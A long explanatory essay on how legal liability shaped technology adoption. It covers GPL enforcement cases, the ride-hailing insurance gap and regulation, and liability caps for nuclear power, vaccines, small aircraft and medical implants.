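Richard Stallman began writing GNU, a free operating system, in 1984. In an interview for *Guarding the Commons* (O'Mahony, 2003), a study of six free-software projects, he explained that if he gave up his rights, a company could improve his code, keep its version secret and draw users away from the free one. He therefore kept the copyright and used it to set conditions.

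Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program without permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission on certain terms. Under version 2, which covers Linux, a manufacturer that sells a router containing GPL code must include the licence text and either the source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it. If the manufacturer has built its own program out of GPL code, it must release that program under the GPL too. A manufacturer that breaks these terms automatically loses its permission, so it infringes copyright with every router it ships after that.

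A company that only runs GPL software on its own machines has none of these duties. Someone at a non-profit foundation told O'Mahony that 90 to 95 percent of users were in this position. The risk therefore falls mainly on companies that sell products that contain GPL code.

### A licence or a contract?

According to O'Mahony, 70 percent of 25,792 projects on SourceForge used the GPL, yet by 2003 no court had ruled on it. Sceptics doubted that it could bind people who had never signed or clicked anything. Moglen (2001), a law professor who represented Stallman's Free Software Foundation (FSF), replied that they had mistaken a licence, which only gives permission, for a contract. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes him comparing it to a dinner invitation, which lets guests enter a house without making them promise anything. Distributors who reject the GPL have no other permission to distribute the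 code, so rejecting it does not help them.

Whether the GPL is a licence or a contract affects what a claimant can win in the United States.

| | If the breach infringes copyright | If the breach is of a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The copyright owner | The parties, and perhaps people the contract was meant to benefit |
| Money | The same damages per work that file sharers faced, or the owner's losses and the infringer's profits | The claimant's losses, which are hard to show when the software is free |
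| Likely court order | Stop distributing the code | Possibly, hand over the source code |

Copyright law gives the owner a stronger threat, but a court cannot use it to make a company publish its own code. The company can remove the GPL code instead. Around 2002, one company that had put GNU tar, a backup program, into its product chose to write a replacement.

### Letters before lawsuits

For the first decade, the FSF enforced the GPL privately. When someone emailed the foundation to report a violation, its staff checked the facts and Moglen contacted the company. He wrote that this happened dozens of times a year and that a quiet first approach was usually enough. In more serious cases, the company had to appoint a senior manager to oversee compliance and report to the foundation. In about ten years he never went to court or insisted on damages.

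Moglen conceded that leniency was probably the only option at first, because an expensive lawsuit might have destroyed the foundation. He said he stayed lenient later because it worked. Companies did not want customers and programmers to see them as thieves of free software, and a violator who complied could expect the foundation to forgive past violations.

He also argued that the GPL had stayed out of court because nobody dared to challenge it. As the foundation's lawyer, he had an interest in saying so. But even a company that thought the GPL was invalid might have complied to avoid legal fees, since it would lose very little by publishing a slightly modified copy of a program that anyone could already download.

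### What the courts decided

The first judgment came from Germany. Harald Welte led the work on netfilter/iptables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. The German branch of Sitecom offered router software containing his code for download without the GPL text or the source. Welte sent a warning on 18 March 2004 and had a court order by 2 April.

The Munich District Court (2004) upheld that order after a hearing in May. It found the GPL's terms valid and added that if they were invalid, Sitecom might have had no right to use the code at all. The court accepted the automatic loss of permission partly because an infringer could regain permission by complying, which made the loss "not particularly severe". Höppner (2004), in *The GPL prevails*, describes this as the first court decision on the GPL anywhere, though he was a trainee at the firm that represented Welte.

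American courts took longer to settle whether breaking a free licence infringed copyright. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, had released model-train control software under the Artistic License, another free licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without crediting the authors. A trial judge treated the licence terms as promises, so Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. In August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the terms were conditions of the permission, so someone who ignored them could be liable for infringement. The reasoning applies readily to the GPL, which also grants permission on conditions.

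Most other American claimants settled before a court reached that question. The main cases were these:

| Case | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Welte v. Sitecom, 2004 | Router software without the GPL text or source code | Order to supply both or stop distributing; Sitecom pays legal costs |
| Welte v. D-Link, 2006 | Device software that broke the GPL | GPL valid; D-Link repays the costs of lawyers, a test purchase and technical analysis |
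| BusyBox developers v. Monsoon, 2007 | Video devices without source code | Settled in 40 days: source code, a compliance officer, notices to customers, an undisclosed payment |
| Jacobsen v. Katzer, 2006–10 | Files copied without credit | Settled after the appeal: $100,000 and a ban on further copying |
| FSF v. Cisco, 2008–09 | Linksys routers without complete source code | Settled: a director for free software, notices to customers, an undisclosed donation |
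| BusyBox claim against Westinghouse, 2009–10 | Televisions without source code | $90,000 in damages, $47,865 in costs, a ban on distribution, surrender of the televisions |

BusyBox is a set of small tools that runs inside many electronic devices. The Software Freedom Law Center's *SFLC Files First Ever U.S. GPL Violation Lawsuit* (2007) announced a claim over BusyBox against Monsoon, and a later suit named 14 electronics companies, including Samsung and Best Buy. One of the 14, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, kept selling its televisions after a warning and refused to hand over evidence, so the court tripled the damages from $30,000 to $90,000, Out-Law News reports. LWN's *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again* reports that Westinghouse was already in a process resembling bankruptcy, so it may never have paid in full.

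Cisco had much more to lose. In 2003, only weeks after it bought Linksys, people began reporting that a popular Linksys router violated the GPL. Discussions lasted five years before the FSF sued. In the meantime, Linksys had released some source code, which volunteers used to build OpenWrt, a free system that now runs on many makers' routers.

### The buyer as claimant

In 2018, Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, bought a Vizio television that contained GPL software. It asked for the source code and, according to PPC Land's *Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* (2026), received six submissions that it considered inadequate. In 2021 it sued as a customer for the code, without asking for money, arguing that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit anyone who receives the software.

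Conservancy's contract claim against Vizio reverses Moglen's position that the GPL is not a contract. Mitchell (2023) reports in *We Were Wrong About the GPLs* that Conservancy's lawyers said in court that its own published guidance and the FSF's had been legally wrong. Vizio argued that the GPL was only a copyright licence, but a federal judge disagreed in May 2022 and sent the case back to a California court. In December 2023 that court held that copyright law did not displace the contract claim.

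On 23 December 2025, the judge in Software Freedom Conservancy's case against Vizio decided that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let buyers reinstall modified software on their televisions. Conservancy called the ruling narrow and said it would keep arguing for the scripts used to install the software. On 17 February 2026, the judge left a jury to decide whether buyers can enforce the GPL and whether Vizio had separately promised the code through a menu on the television. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) notes that Conservancy would also have to prove that the breach harmed it. PPC Land reported a trial date of 10 August 2026.

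A win for buyers would change the risk for every company that sells devices containing GPL code. In the adoption inequality, the number of possible lawsuits stays fixed while the number of violators grows, but if every buyer could sue, each television sold would add a possible claimant. However, few buyers would hire a lawyer to obtain source code they cannot read, so the likely claimants would still be organisations such as Conservancy.

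### Why the penalties stayed low

Companies put GPL code into millions of products before any court had ruled on the license, and those that broke its terms rarely paid much. Suppose a router maker would have to spend $20,000 to comply before launch. If it ignores the GPL, it has a 5 percent chance of hearing from a copyright owner, and complying then would cost $60,000, including lawyers and a donation. Ignoring the GPL has an expected cost of $3,000, so the company could choose to do so even if it judged the odds correctly.

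*Scary Copyleft* (Mitchell, 2020), a licensing lawyer's assessment, similarly concludes that "the risk is very low" unless the code belongs to a company or to a determined programmer with legal experience. Owners first have to discover the violation, and Mitchell adds that any consequences are unlikely to arrive during the few years a manager is accountable for.

The collective tail risk from GPL enforcement was small, partly because of the law but largely because of who held the claims. American statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, so a company that ships a million televisions containing BusyBox owes no more under that rule than one that ships a thousand. A ban on sales could cost far more, and the claimants could have used that threat to demand large payments. Instead, they generally settled for source code and a promise to comply with the license. They gained more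 from another company that used and improved their software than from one that abandoned it out of fear.

Public records may make the claimants look more lenient than they were. According to National Law Review, disputes over open-source licences rarely reach court because advocacy groups usually settle them. Non-profits have reason to publicise these settlements, but a company that pays a private claimant has reason to keep quiet about it. Even the published settlements with Monsoon and Cisco do not disclose the amounts paid.

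### A claimant who wanted money

Patrick McHardy, a former leader of the netfilter team, enforced his copyright with different aims. In the 2010s he approached dozens of companies in Germany over violations that were often minor, and asked each to sign a declaration that it would stop, with a penalty for any further breach. This is a common German procedure, but he would then return with another violation in the same company's products and claim the penalty. Products contain a great deal of software, so a company that had fixed one violation could easily have others. Nobody outside these dealings knows how much he collected.

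McHardy used the same licence and the same country's courts as Welte, so the law alone had not kept penalties low. He could act alone because contributors to Linux keep the copyright in their own code. The FSF instead asks contributors to GNU to transfer theirs, so a single organisation can decide when to sue. O'Mahony found that only two of the six projects she studied asked for such transfers, and that Linux used the fewest legal protections. A company that trusted the Linux community's good intentions was therefore relying on thousands of separate copyright owners to show restraint.

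The community's rules existed before the McHardy dispute became public, but the dispute made them more important. In 2015, Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published their *Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*, based on guidelines from 2001. Conservancy's enforcement policy makes compliance the main goal. The netfilter team suspended McHardy in 2016. In October 2017, Linux kernel developers promised to permanently restore the rights of first-time violators who fixed the problem within 30 days of a notice.

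Such promises bind only the people who make them. Litigation restrained McHardy instead. He withdrew a claim against the electronics company Geniatech in 2018 after an appeals court in Cologne questioned it. In 2022 he and the netfilter team reached a legally binding settlement that requires a majority vote of the team to enforce netfilter's copyrights, including to collect old penalties.

### How many companies break the terms

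Reports of violations are a poor guide to how common violations are. One of O'Mahony's informants received two to five reports a week but found about one valid case every two weeks, so between 75 and 90 percent of reports were mistaken. Other violations go unnoticed because few buyers inspect the software in their routers.

Audits find far more problems. Black Duck, a company that sells software audits, reported in 2025 that 56 percent of the 965 commercial codebases it had examined the year before contained licence conflicts. It does many of these audits when one company is buying another, so the codebases are not a random sample. A conflict means only that the licence terms of two components, or of a component and the product, appear incompatible, which may never lead to a breach if the company does not distribute the software.

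An older audit looked at products that companies had already distributed. In 2011, OpenLogic, which sold tools for managing open-source licences, scanned 635 popular phone and tablet apps and found 66 that contained code under the GPL, its close relative the LGPL or the Apache licence. Of these, 71 percent failed to meet basic terms such as including the licence text. Both companies profit from worry about compliance, but even if the true rate were a third of OpenLogic's, about one in four of those apps would have breached a licence. Lawsuits over such breaches were rare.

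## Ride-hailing: growth first, rules and insurance later

Ride-hailing companies put large numbers of extra drivers on city streets before anyone had settled who would pay for their crashes. Some of the people at risk were pedestrians who had never used the service. Programmers who owned GPL code could be lenient because selling a router without its source code does not injure anyone.

### From limousines to private cars

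Uber started with a service that was close to legal. R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, dates its founding to March 2009 in San Francisco and says it first offered limousines with professional drivers. In 2010 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines across the state, and San Francisco's transport agency sent it letters ordering it to stop. According to VentureBeat, their main complaints were that the company had no carrier's permit and charged by the mile instead of at a flat or hourly rate. The company changed its name from UberCab to Uber, promised to cooperate and kept operating. Its chief executive, Ryan Graves, argued that it only connected passengers with drivers the state had already licensed.

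In 2012 two rivals, Lyft and SideCar, went further and let people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. According to Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, Uber at first lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Then Uber copied them. In an April policy paper, Uber (2013) explained that it had held back because drivers might face fines or criminal charges, but that regulators in most cities had chosen not to enforce the rules. In Granovetter's terms, Lyft and SideCar had low thresholds, and Uber joined after seeing them go largely unpunished.

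California did try to enforce its rules. In November 2012 its Public Utilities Commission cited Lyft, SideCar and Uber for $20,000 each. The violations included carrying passengers without proof of liability insurance on file (CPUC, 2012). But in December the commission began to write new rules, and in 2013 it reached settlements that let the companies operate in the meantime. A taxi association complained that these settlements approved the new business before anyone had decided whether it was lawful.

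CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a legal class called the transportation network company. Uber had argued that it was not a passenger carrier and that the commission had no authority over internet services. The commission answered that passengers were paying for rides, however they ordered them. It required each company to hold a permit, check drivers' criminal records, train them and carry $1 million of liability insurance per incident, compared with $750,000 for a small limousine. But it refused to say whether drivers were employees or contractors, calling that a matter of the companies' business model.

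### The time between rides

Standard personal car insurance does not cover paid driving. In January 2013, a group representing six of the largest US car insurers had told the commission that no insurance would cover a crash in a private car carrying paying passengers. The commission replied that the company's $1 million policy would apply even if the driver's did not. But it required that policy only while drivers were "providing TNC services", a phrase it did not define.

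A driver with the app open but no passenger could therefore be covered by neither their own insurance nor the company's. According to Insurance Journal (2014), people had assumed that the driver's own insurance covered this time. Uber had no reason to correct them. When the commission proposed its rules, Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) welcomed them and said that UberX, its service using private cars, had included safety and insurance safeguards from the start.

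On the evening of 31 December 2013, a driver turning at a San Francisco crossing hit a family of three, killing six-year-old Sofia Liu and injuring her mother and brother. He told police he was looking for a passenger on UberX (Kelly 2014, *Closing the App Gap with Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies*). The next day Uber said he "was not providing services on the Uber system" at the time, and it refused to pay for the family's injuries. Uber said the driver's personal insurer was willing to pay, but his policy was worth only $30,000. The family's law firm put the medical bills alone at more than $500,000 and said the driver had no other assets (Dolan 2017, *Looking Back On The Impact Of The First Uber Wrongful Death Lawsuit*). That left at least $470,000 unpaid, before any compensation for the death.

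The family sued Uber, which settled in 2015 for an undisclosed sum. Three years later, a jury convicted the driver of misdemeanour vehicular manslaughter (Shoot, 2018, *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted of Vehicular Manslaughter in San Francisco Lawsuit*). Because the case settled, it never established whether a ride-hailing company is liable for its drivers between rides.

The insurance rule changed much faster than the lawsuit progressed. In March 2014, after a public outcry, Uber and Lyft extended their cover to drivers waiting for a request (Rhodan, 2014, *Uber and Lyft Announce Changes to Driver Insurance Policies*). In June the commission proposed dividing a driver's time into three periods and requiring $1 million of cover in all three. An official admitted to Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication, that the earlier decision had contained "some ambiguity". The companies objected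 to the cost, and a revised proposal in July cut the requirement for the waiting period to $300,000. A state law, AB 2293, then set the amounts.

| What the driver is doing | Company cover under the 2013 rules, as Uber read them | Cover after Uber's change in March 2014 | Minimum cover under the 2014 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting with the app on | None | Up to $100,000 per crash for injuries and $25,000 for property | $50,000 per person and $100,000 per crash for injuries, $30,000 for property, and $200,000 more if that is not enough |
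| Driving to a passenger | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Carrying a passenger | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Even the new law would have guaranteed the Liu family no more than $300,000 for their injuries, well short of the medical bills. The required coverage also depends on the driver's status in the app rather than on how badly anyone was hurt. The California Department of Insurance (2014), one of the agencies that had pressed for clearer rules, pointed out that a Lyft driver involved in a fatal crash near Sacramento that Halloween had already accepted a ride. His case therefore fell under the $1 million requirement.

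Uber and the insurers then took a similar arrangement to other states as a model bill. CapitolBeatOK's *UBER distributes proposed ‘TNC’ insurance* reports that the bill required the company or driver to carry $1 million of cover from the moment a driver set off for a passenger. In return, personal insurers could exclude ride-hailing altogether, much as some insurers now exclude AI. The exclusion did less harm here because the law required someone else to provide the missing cover. By 2017 nearly every US state had a law on ride-hailing.

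### Who paid during the gap years

Injured people and their health insurers carried much of the risk. A pedestrian hit by a driver waiting for a ride request could claim on a policy, though the insurer might lawfully refuse to pay, or sue the driver, who often had too little money to pay damages.

Passengers were better protected, at least with Uber, which promised in its 2013 policy paper to insure every ridesharing trip for $1 million. But the California Senate Insurance Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2014) reports lawyers' complaints that most companies' terms tried to exempt the companies from all liability and made users waive a jury trial. Drivers were also at risk, because a liability policy covers harm they cause to others but not their own injuries or cars. In March 2014 the insurance department found that drivers for companies other than Uber and Lyft still had the coverage gaps it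 had identified in January.

The number of people hurt by drivers in the waiting period is unknown. The Liu case became famous because a child died and the driver mentioned the app to police. Drivers had good reason not to mention that they were working, so someone with a broken wrist might have collected from the driver's personal insurer without the insurer ever finding out.

Taxi owners also lost heavily, though not through liability. Kang reports that the price of a medallion, the permit needed to run a New York taxi, fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016. Much of that value had come from rules that kept competitors out, so passengers gained part of what owners lost. But owners who had borrowed to buy medallions had relied on a law that the city did not enforce against their new rivals.

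### Growing too big to ban

Uber expected to change the law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines its title term as going into a business with a plan that relies heavily on getting the law changed. Unlike a company that lobbies to protect an already legal business, a regulatory entrepreneur starts one whose legality is in doubt. The business can succeed without a new statute, because a reliable promise not to enforce the old one is just as valuable.

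Barry and Pollman describe companies that read the law in their own favour, open without asking permission, and then grow as fast as they can, sometimes at a loss. Uber usually kept 20 percent of each fare, but at one point it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by a quarter and still paid drivers their share of the old fare. For a ride that had cost $20, the passenger would pay $15 and the driver would receive $16, so Uber would lose a dollar. Each extra customer is also a voter who will complain if the service disappears.

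When regulators act, the company asks those customers for help. After Virginia ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of angry emails arrived within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told officials to leave Uber's drivers alone. When New York's mayor wanted to limit Uber's growth, users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

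This is similar to the collective moral hazard of banks that expect a rescue if they fail together, except that here a company worked to make the rescue more likely. In the adoption condition, *r*(*n*) was the chance that lawmakers would cancel the liability when a technology had *n* users. Uber spent money to raise *n* and to make a crackdown politically harder at any given *n*. It also repeatedly paid its drivers' fines in Paris, so the penalty meant to deter them cost them nothing.

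Barry and Pollman think the strategy suits only some businesses. The company must be able to add users cheaply, reach them easily and appeal to both rich and poor, since studies find that lawmakers respond most to high earners while the public sympathises with people who are struggling. Companies can treat fines as a business expense, but running an unlicensed money-transfer service is a crime punishable by prison in some states, and mobile payment firms have been more cautious as a result. The strategy also works better against city and state rules, which are easier to change than national ones.

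Barry and Pollman quote the investor Yishan Wong, who advised that if a start-up breaks a fairly minor law, its officers risk little more than the company being sued out of existence. Investors can lose only what they put in, while a success can be worth billions, so they have the same reason to gamble as Shavell's judgment-proof adopters.

### When popularity was not enough

Napster was also popular and grew quickly, but a court shut it down. Kang argues that popularity sways only governments, because private parties with a right to sue, such as record companies, do not need users' votes. In the United States, taxi companies sued to force regulators to act, but courts dismissed most of their claims.

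European taxi companies had better legal options. In 2015, a Frankfurt court ruled for a taxi group and banned UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, throughout Germany. In December 2017, in a case brought by Barcelona taxi drivers, the European Union's highest court ruled that Uber provided a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one. In France, Uber kept running UberPop after a new law made it illegal, then suspended it in July 2015, days after police detained two of its executives. Barry and Pollman's point about criminal penalties would predict this.

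London's regulator acted against Uber despite the service's popularity, and Uber stayed in the city but had to make concessions on safety. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing among other things how the company reported serious crimes. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against the decision. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court granted it a 15-month licence after it had changed its practices. The authority refused again in 2019, and a court again gave Uber a licence in 2020.

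In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft campaigned against city rules on ride-hailing, lost a public vote in May 2016 by 56 to 44 percent, and left. Kang notes that three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car and relatively few relied on ride-hailing. Smaller companies that accepted the rules filled the gap, and most residents said they managed without Uber and Lyft. The state legislature later overrode the city's rules and gave the companies the ones they wanted. A company that loses in one city can therefore still get its way if it persuades a higher level of government.

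Electric scooter companies copied Uber's approach and did worse. Bird, Lime and others spread to 125 cities in about a year by leaving scooters on pavements without permission. Many residents saw the scooters only as obstacles, and when Bird and Lime urged users to protest in Santa Monica, they could not persuade the city. Scooters annoyed non-riders every day. The harm from an uninsured UberX driver was much worse but much rarer, so few voters saw it.

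### Lawbreaking as a way to make law

Kang defends the strategy up to a point. Taxi rules had protected existing companies for decades, mostly unnoticed by the public. If Uber had asked for permission first, regulators might have refused before anyone had tried the service, and voters would never have known what it was like. By opening illegally, Uber forced officials to decide and gave the public enough experience with the service to judge their decision.

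His best example is Miami-Dade County. Its rules required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and to pay more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber ignored them, signed up more than 10,000 drivers and paid their fines. When the chair of the county commission proposed rules that Uber called hostile, the company asked customers to write in, and the chair withdrew the proposal within days. The commission then legalised ride-hailing and relaxed the rules for taxis too. The old booking rule seems to have protected only taxi owners.

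Kang does not claim that the companies were public-spirited. He also points out that experience can turn voters against a business. New Yorkers who had experienced the effects of Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to visitors, came to support strict limits on it.

The argument is weak because customers learn mostly about what happens to them. Someone who has taken 200 rides knows that the cars come quickly and cost less than taxis, but has learned almost nothing about the insurance of a driver who hits a pedestrian. Hertwig's experiments found the same problem with rare losses, but here the loss may fall on a stranger. The companies also shaped what the public knew. During its New York campaign, Uber added a button to its app that supposedly showed waiting times under the mayor's plan, and the wait shown was consistently 25 minutes. Even after California had legalised ride-hailing,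 the CPUC found that Uber's subsidiary had failed to hand over required data, such as how many ride requests drivers accepted in each area. An official had set the penalty at $7.3 million.

### Did ride-hailing make roads safer?

Uber and its supporters argued that ride-hailing would save lives by keeping drunk people from driving. But ride-hailing adds traffic, because drivers circle while they wait and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Economists disagree about whether it increases or reduces traffic deaths overall.

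John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi compared US cities before and after ride-hailing arrived, using cities it had not yet reached as a comparison group. They found that road deaths rose about 3 percent after it arrived, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Traffic, fuel use and new car registrations also rose, which supports the explanation that ride-hailing put more cars on the road.

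Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis used Uber data on the number of rides each month in each small area to estimate that ride-hailing cut total road deaths by 4 percent and alcohol-related deaths by about 6 percent. About 37,000 people died on US roads each year in the late 2010s, so the two studies' estimates range from about 1,100 extra deaths a year to about 1,500 fewer.

The disagreement is mainly about how to measure ride-hailing. Measuring it by arrival date treats a city with a few dozen drivers in the suburbs the same as one with thousands downtown. Anderson and Davis found that arrival dates explained less than 3 percent of the variation in actual use between areas. When they used arrival dates themselves, their estimates were inconsistent and could have been due to chance. These findings favour their result. But people also use ride-hailing more in places and months that differ in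 other ways, such as where nightlife is growing, and detailed ride data do not solve that problem. Other researchers also cannot easily check their work, because the data belong to Uber.

A city government could not detect either effect from its own death counts. A city with 100 road deaths a year would have about three more or four fewer, while the total commonly changes by ten through chance alone. A drop in deaths would also leave open who should pay for a crash, because a family whose child dies in one gains nothing when a drunk driver elsewhere takes a ride home.

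### Drivers, insurance costs and verdicts up to 2026

In 2013 the CPUC declined to decide whether drivers are employees, and California took more than a decade to resolve the question. A 2019 state law threatened to make them employees, which would have raised the companies' costs and made them liable for drivers' negligence at work. In 2020 the companies sponsored a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that classed drivers as contractors with some guaranteed benefits. Voters approved it, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The UK Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in 2021 that Uber's British drivers were "workers" entitled to a minimum wage and paid holidays. Unlike rulings on individual crashes, each of these rulings affected a whole workforce at once.

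Insurance costs became the next dispute. AB 2293 had also required $1 million of uninsured-motorist cover, which pays when another driver causes the crash and has too little insurance. The California Assembly Insurance Committee says lawmakers chose that figure when the industry was new and data did not exist. Senator Christopher Cabaldon told a hearing recorded by CalMatters that it was largely what one of the companies carried at the time. Taxis and buses did not have to carry that much. According to the California State Assembly (2025), lawmakers had not revised the 2014 insurance requirements since.

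In August 2025 Uber and Lyft agreed to back a bill letting drivers unionise and bargain collectively, Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025) reports. In exchange, lawmakers cut the uninsured-motorist requirement to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash (Assemblymember Berman's office, 2025). The change began in January 2026. Uber's *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State* presents the cut as a way to lower fares, saying that the old rule encouraged lawyers to inflate minor claims. The cut also moves some of the loss back to passengers. If an uninsured driver causes a passenger $400,000 of injuries, the old cover could have paid all of it, while the new minimum leaves $340,000 to the passenger or a health insurer. The $1 million of liability cover for crashes that the ride-hailing driver causes did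 not change.

Passengers sexually assaulted by drivers have brought a different kind of claim. A driver's car insurance is of little use to them, and the company's main defence is that it did not commit the crime or employ the man who did. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety but owed nothing, because its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix found that Uber had not been negligent but ordered it to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said a driver had raped her, because the driver had appeared to be acting as Uber's agent. Later juries are free to disagree, but courts hold trials like these partly to help both sides estimate the value of the thousands of similar claims.

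## Technologies that stalled until liability was capped or settled

Several technologies stalled or lost their suppliers until lawmakers or judges limited who would have to pay. File sharing, Linux and ride-hailing are well known because they spread, while products that companies decided not to make leave far less evidence. Looking only at the well-known cases therefore makes unresolved liability seem like a minor obstacle.

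### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but a severe accident could have cost a utility or reactor supplier more than the company was worth. Insurers had almost no accident records to estimate the odds from, and there were too few reactors for the combined premiums to pay for a disaster at one of them. The insurers pooled their money to share the risk of each reactor, but together they offered only $60 million of cover.

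The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which the government would provide up to $500 million. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, say the Act was meant to ensure that victims could collect and to keep the threat of enormous claims from deterring private companies.

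In 1975 Congress began to replace government money with industry money for compensating victims of nuclear accidents. If an accident costs more than the power station's insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors must now share the rest equally, up to a limit. *Price-Anderson Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the 2025 figures.

| Source of money for one accident | 1957 | February 2025 |
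|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Federal government | $500 million | None for large reactors |
| Owners of all large reactors, after the accident | None | $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge |

Adjusted for inflation, the 1957 limit would be a little over $6 billion today. Owners would pay their share at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full sum could take more than six years. The arrangement, which some scholars want to copy for AI, is designed to spread the loss from an accident at one power station across the whole industry. Each owner faces a large but limited loss and has a reason to care how safely the others operate.

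The Act also requires reactor owners to take on all liability to the public, so a victim does not have to work out whether the operator or a pump manufacturer was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences.

It is hard to prove that the cap was necessary. The Congressional Research Service calls it crucial to the start of the nuclear industry, which still describes it as a condition for building any new reactor. But reactor companies benefit from the cap, and nobody can observe what they would have built without it. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the Act has worked, though the regulator commissioned their report and nuclear insurers contributed to it.

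Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. No accident has reached the cap so far. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $160 million of insurance required at the time. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above that amount.

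### Vaccines and small aircraft

In the early 1980s, growing numbers of American parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. The suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The price of a dose rose from less than 50 cents in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986.

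The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited vaccine makers' liability and set up a compensation fund, funded by a tax on each dose. Families can claim from it without proving negligence. Unlike the nuclear cap, this scheme builds the expected cost of injuries into the price of the product.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite Amy Finkelstein's study of three policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new ones. One was the 1986 Act, but the other two increased demand without changing liability, so the study is only partial evidence that limiting liability revived research.

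Small aircraft are a more doubtful case. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Planes can fly for decades, so a company could face a claim over a plane it had built 30 years earlier and several owners had since repaired. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed making piston-engined planes.

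But recession, high interest rates, the loss of tax breaks and a large stock of good second-hand planes had also reduced demand. Annual shipments have never returned to a quarter of their 1978 level, which suggests that liability was only part of the problem. Claims over old planes, which manufacturers cited, are also a poor reason to stop production, because a company owes the same compensation for those planes whether or not it builds new ones. The claims could still matter indirectly, if insurers raised their prices or lenders feared that the company would go bankrupt.

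### Medical implants

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, bought a polymer from the chemical company DuPont and used about five cents' worth in each implant. In the late 1980s, surgeons noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 and could not pay damages, so patients turned to DuPont. A total of 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the sales and spent ten years and more than $40 million defending the lawsuits.

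DuPont then stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves and pacemakers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. A survey for the device makers' trade association found that about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

The suppliers had little reason to take the risk. For every $1 million they earned from selling polymers to other industries, they earned about $50 from implants. Suppose a supplier makes $10,000 a year from a heart-valve company and estimates a 1 percent chance of spending $40 million on lawyers. Its expected legal cost is $400,000. Because it cannot easily tell a careful customer from one like Vitek, it does better to refuse all implant makers.

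Galasso and Luo measured how this affected the development of new implants. They sorted US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories and used a text search to find those in which at least 80 percent of patents concerned implants. They then compared how patenting changed after 1990 in these and in other categories, using the same method as Wen and colleagues' study of Linux. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves have put off doctors and patients.

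After 1990, each implant category gained an estimated 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected without the lawsuits, a fall of 36 percent. Implants and the comparison group had followed similar patenting trends until 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to US regulators for the riskiest class of implants fell by about half.

Other evidence also suggests that the suppliers' withdrawal was the main cause. The number of implant operations in hospitals did not fall significantly compared with other operations, so demand seems to have stayed steady. Foreign implant makers could more easily buy from suppliers that American patients were unlikely to sue, and their patenting held up better than that of American firms. Research on the polymers themselves did not slow, even at DuPont, because implants made up such a small part of the polymer market.

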